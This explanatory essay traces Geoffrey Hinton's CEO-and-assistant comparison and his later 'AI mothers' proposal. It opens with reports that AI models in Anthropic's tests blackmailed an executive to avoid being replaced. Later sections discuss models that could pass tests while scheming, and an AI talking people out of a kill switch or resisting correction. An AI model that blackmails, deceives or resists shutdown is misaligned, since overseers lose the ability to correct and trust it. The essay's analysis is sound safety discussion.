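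Nobody told the 16 models to threaten Kyle, but 12 of them blackmailed him in more than half of their 100 runs. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick, given the same prompt, never did.

Anthropic also varied the models' reasons for acting. In some versions, the company planned to replace Alex but did not object to its goal. In others, the company's new strategy conflicted with Alex's goal, but the emails made clear that Alex would not be replaced. Either reason alone was enough to make some models misbehave, and no model misbehaved when both were absent. This fits the argument about subgoals, since nobody had given the models a goal of harming anyone.

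The rates do not show how often an AI assistant in a real company would do this. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail would seem to be the only way for Alex to protect its goal, partly by making the rest of the board unreachable. It found that models preferred ethical options when they had them, and at the time it knew of no such case in real use. Claude also misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes another writer's informal test, which suggested that the models' attempts to preserve themselves depended on a single line of their instructions that seems to have hinted at what they should care about. This makes the result narrower, but it is still relevant because people often write careless instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the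 point of the exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers, which is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast.

It is also uncertain why the models did it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports Anthropic's later view that the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the models may have been imitating the AI in such text more than reasoning that an assistant who is replaced cannot reach her goal. Hinton's argument depends on that reasoning, which would not go away if people wrote more favorable stories about AI.

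Whatever the cause, Anthropic found that it could train the behaviour away. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This cut misbehaviour to about zero in the test, even though there the model faced the dilemma itself. Training on cases close to the test also improved the score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the original evaluation without resorting to blackmail.

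These results favour LeCun's view, since they show that developers can change how an assistant treats her boss, and that teaching by example can work in situations the examples did not cover. But they come from particular tests, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists later case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by a writer who is quite positive about current models, treats bad behaviour that people can easily detect and train away as the easy case. The hard case is a model whose behaviour its developers can no longer judge. Like Cotra's eight-year-old, they could not tell whether a perfect score came from a saint or a schemer.

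## How the comparison spread and what Hinton has said since

### The audience for the episode

The YouTube video of the episode had 12.0 million views, according to a page online by 18 May 2026 on Podex, a website that turns episodes of The Diary Of A CEO into lists of advice. That count is for the whole interview, so it doesn't show how many people know the CEO comparison. The comparison takes less than a minute and comes almost halfway through, so many viewers may have left before it.

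By that time the video's title had also changed from "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" to "They Keep Silencing Me But I'm Trying to Warn Them". Summify, a site that publishes machine-generated summaries, lists the original video under the new title, so this was not a second upload. An audio listing of The Diary Of A CEO still had the old title in May 2026.

The new title is as doubtful as the old one, because Hinton does not sound like someone who keeps being silenced. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75, and that he timed his departure from Google so he could speak freely to The New York Times.

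### What people quoted instead

Web searches for the comparison's wording turn up no separate clip, post or news article that carries it, so there is no basis for calling it viral. Some clips may exist on social media, where they are hard to find by their wording. But without dated examples, one can't tell where people cut the passage, how they captioned it or whether they kept the words "nice scenario". Readers can find the comparison in a full transcript, such as the one from The Singju Post (2025), which has those words and both endings.

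Early accounts of the episode highlighted remarks other than the CEO comparison. The podcast's trailer opens with "Train to be a plumber", and so does Madan's article. Hinton gave this advice because he thought AI would take a long time to match people at physical manipulation. Podcast Insider, which summarises The Diary Of A CEO, highlighted the remark about asking a chicken. Podex's six takeaways include the advice to learn a trade, but not the CEO comparison.

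Editors may have passed over the CEO comparison because it needs a set-up and two endings and gives no advice, while the plumber line tells people what to do in five words. eWeek did use a still from the podcast interview to illustrate *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* (Shein, 2025), its story on Hinton's speech in Las Vegas that August.

### Hinton's own assistant

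Hinton had been talking about assistants for some months before the podcast, because his university gave him a personal assistant, his first, after he won the Nobel Prize in 2024. A few weeks later he spoke to heads of personnel from large companies, in a talk published as Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*. He said that she already understood quite a lot about him and that it was wonderful. If AI could give everybody an assistant like that, he said, it would be "sort of the good scenario", and he advised companies to move towards it. This version of the comparison did not include a CEO or a bad outcome.

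He returned to the subject in June 2025, the same month as the podcast, in Valence's *What Leaders Need to Understand About AI with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton* (2025). He had begun to wonder whether he still needed his assistant, since he usually found only about 30 things to deal with in his mailbox. Then he woke earlier than usual one morning and found hundreds. She had been dealing with the rest before he looked. She had also been telling his former students, very politely, that he was busy. He learned this from the students, who noticed that the replies didn't sound like him.

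Hinton was in a milder version of the CEO's position. He had underestimated how much his assistant did because she did it so well, and he learned of her mistakes from people who knew him well enough to be suspicious. The CEO in the comparison has no such people. Hinton may have had his own assistant in mind when he described the CEO's. The timing fits, but this is a guess.

In the same talk he described "the good scenario" as a symbiosis in which AI does the mundane things and people learn faster and lead more interesting lives. He had now used the phrase for three different futures in less than a year. The dumb CEO was one way he imagined things going well, and probably not a forecast he had settled on.

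### Mothers instead of assistants

On 12 August 2025, eight weeks after the episode came out, Hinton told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He blamed "tech bros" for the belief that people must be dominant and AI submissive. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) reports that he rejected the assistant because "an assistant is someone you can fire", whereas nobody can fire their mother.

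Hinton had already used the example of a mother and baby on the podcast, a little over ten minutes before the CEO comparison. Bartlett had asked whether he was like his own dog, and needed to find a way to stop his owner from wiping him out. Hinton replied that there was one example of this working. Mothers are smarter than babies, but babies are in control, because a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. In June he used this only as evidence that a less intelligent being can sometimes get its way. By August he was proposing that developers build AI to be like the mother, which fits his remark to Zhao in December that he had held the view "just for a few months".

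He explained the mother and baby model most fully in that December interview. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one. Evolution put a huge amount of work into making that possible. Hormones reward a mother for being nice to her baby, and she cares about it. Exponential's *Beyond Doom with AI* reports that he had also mentioned social pressure at Ai4. Hinton wants developers to build a similar instinct into AI, so that it cares more about people than about itself.

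A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code, including whatever makes it care about people. Hinton answers that it would judge any such change by what it already cares about. Most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off, because the baby would suffer, and an AI that cared about people would refuse for the same reason. This is a good argument if developers get the caring right, but if they get it slightly wrong, the same reasoning implies that the AI would resist their attempts to correct it.

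Hinton also came closer to retelling the CEO comparison in this interview than anywhere else since the podcast. He told Zhao that the big technology companies see themselves as the boss and AI as a "very intelligent executive assistant, probably female", who is much smarter than they are and makes everything work while they get the credit. He likened them to the captain in Star Trek, who says "make it so" and leaves the crew to work out how. The assistant is the same as in June, but the boss is now a technology executive who wants credit and money instead of the former CEO's dumb son. Hinton had presented the arrangement as the good scenario, but here he called it "a hopeless view".

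In spring 2026 he took this argument to DiscoveryX, a technology conference in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he urged technology leaders to stop trying to make superintelligent AI submit to people and serve as their executive assistant. According to one of his slides, an AI with maternal instincts would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". When someone in the audience asked about his estimate of a 10 to 20% risk of extinction, he said he "optimistically" believed the risk was less than 15%.

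At the Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton asked how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a much more intelligent system. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports him saying it would be like asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. Like the CEO, the five-year-old has to direct someone far more capable, but without the CEO's comfort. Field's account does not mention mothers, but the two images fit together because a child who can't supervise an adult depends on the adult's care to be safe.

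### Whether he contradicted himself

Hinton called much the same picture nice in June and hopeless in December, mostly because he was judging different things. In June he described an outcome in which the assistant already runs everything and the CEO's happiness depends on her goodwill. In August and December he was judging a plan in which people expect a superintelligence to stay obedient because they are the boss and could dismiss it. The June comparison already counts against this plan, because a CEO who doesn't understand that he isn't in control would be foolish to rely on his power to fire her. The good scenario lasts only if the assistant never decides that the company can do without him, and the mother and baby model is a proposal for making sure of that.

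Hinton gave Zhao a reason why firing the assistant would fail. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had suggested that people could always have a kill switch. Hinton replied that a much smarter AI would persuade whoever controlled the switch not to use it, by explaining that the electricity would stop and the world would starve. He offered this as an example of persuasion, but the AI might only have to tell the truth, because switching it off would be a disaster if it were running the power stations. The CEO has the same problem, since he can't expect the company to keep working after he dismisses the assistant who runs it.

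The power to fire an assistant may also be dangerous in itself, because it gives her a reason to act first. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the threat of replacement alone made some models misbehave. A mother has less to fear from her baby. Hinton does not seem to have made this argument himself, but it would support his preference for mothers.

In December, Hinton told Zhao that for a while he "couldn't see a good scenario", although he had described one to Bartlett in June. Perhaps he meant that he had not seen how to reach one.

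The more important difference is that the CEO chooses what the company should do, even if he chooses badly. A baby can get itself fed by crying, but its mother decides where it lives and what it eats, and she will take a knife away from it however loudly it cries. The CEO has formal authority without real authority, and the baby has neither. When Hinton says the baby controls its mother, he means that it can make her attend to its needs, which is much less than people usually mean by control. People who adopted his mother-and-baby model would give up the control he had said the CEO still has "in some sense", but they would have a better reason to expect kindness.

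Hinton told Zhao that the leaders of big technology companies won't like a model in which "we're the babies".

### Objections to the mother and baby model

According to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton told the Ai4 audience that it wasn't clear to him how to build a maternal instinct into AI technically, but that researchers had to work on it. The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that it is possible because, in Boran's summary, maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. This objection means that developers can't simply copy the one example Hinton has, though it doesn't rule out producing the same devotion in another way.

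Boran adds that machines could at best simulate caring, and that a simulation does not guarantee what they will do when their incentives change. This objection is harder to answer because an AI that cares and one that only pretends to could both pass every test, like Cotra's saints and schemers. Hinton similarly said at the Hinton Lectures that getting a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended.

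Hinton has called for more research to find a method of making AI not want to take over, and he has suggested how to organise it. Each country would set up an institute with access to that country's smartest AI. The institutes would test possible methods and share the ones that worked, without revealing how their AI systems were built. Hinton expects no cooperation between governments on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, but he thinks they would cooperate on this because none of them wants AI to take over. The plan depends on his belief that making AI safe is more or less separate from making it smarter. If a safety technique also revealed how to build a more capable system, governments would have a reason to keep it secret.

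A second objection is that some mothers harm their children. Bartlett raised it on the podcast, and Hinton agreed that in those cases the baby is not in control "and then bad things happen". At Ai4 he claimed only that "most of" the AI mothers would want to keep their maternal instinct. By December he was arguing that the other AI mothers would keep a rogue one under control. This could work if failures were rare and independent. But Hinton also stresses that developers can make exact copies of a digital intelligence, and copies of a badly made mother would all have the same fault.

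In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Dupré questions whether there is a maternal instinct to copy. Many women do not feel an immediate connection with their baby, and researchers have found that mothers often learn the attachment over time. This is a fair criticism of Hinton's biological claim, but it may help his proposal. If people can learn to care, perhaps developers can train a system to care without reproducing an instinct.

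Dupré also doubts that dominating AI and being mothered by it are the only choices. At Ai4, Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, called for collaborative relationships between people and AI. This sounds much like the symbiosis Hinton described two months earlier. He would probably say that collaboration works only while each side needs the other, and that a superintelligence might not need people for long.

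Boran mainly objects that the proposal is sexist. She does not accuse Hinton of intending this, but she thinks he treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Hinton told Zhao that wanting to be the boss and keep AI subservient was "a sort of classic male view of the world". The assistant in his podcast comparison was also a "she" who did the work while a man felt great. Speaking of parents instead would weaken the model little, since it only requires someone who is more capable than the child and devoted to it. Boran would prefer governance and accountability, which Hinton also wants. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he compared regulation to a car's steering wheel at Ai4 in August 2026.

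The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, rejected his model the day after his 2025 speech. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she said at the same conference, in remarks quoted by Egan. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity. A year later, on stage with Hinton, she insisted that "AI is a tool".

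Li's objection is strong if AI remains a tool, because people would then be giving up their agency for nothing. Hinton thinks it will not remain one. If he is right, people can't keep their agency just by insisting on it. Li would still have a point about what they lose, because even a kind mother doesn't treat her grown children with much dignity if she decides everything for them.

Andrew Ng, who once led the research team Google Brain, disputed a different part of Hinton's picture on the same stage. He said that people have a huge amount of context that AI lacks, including "a deep understanding of our businesses", and that he saw no plausible way for AI to catch up for many decades. Unlike Hinton's CEO, the boss in Ng's account knows things about the company that the assistant doesn't. But much of that knowledge is in emails, records and conversations, and companies are already giving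 their AI agents access to these. Hinton's own assistant learned within a year which of his letters he would want to answer himself.
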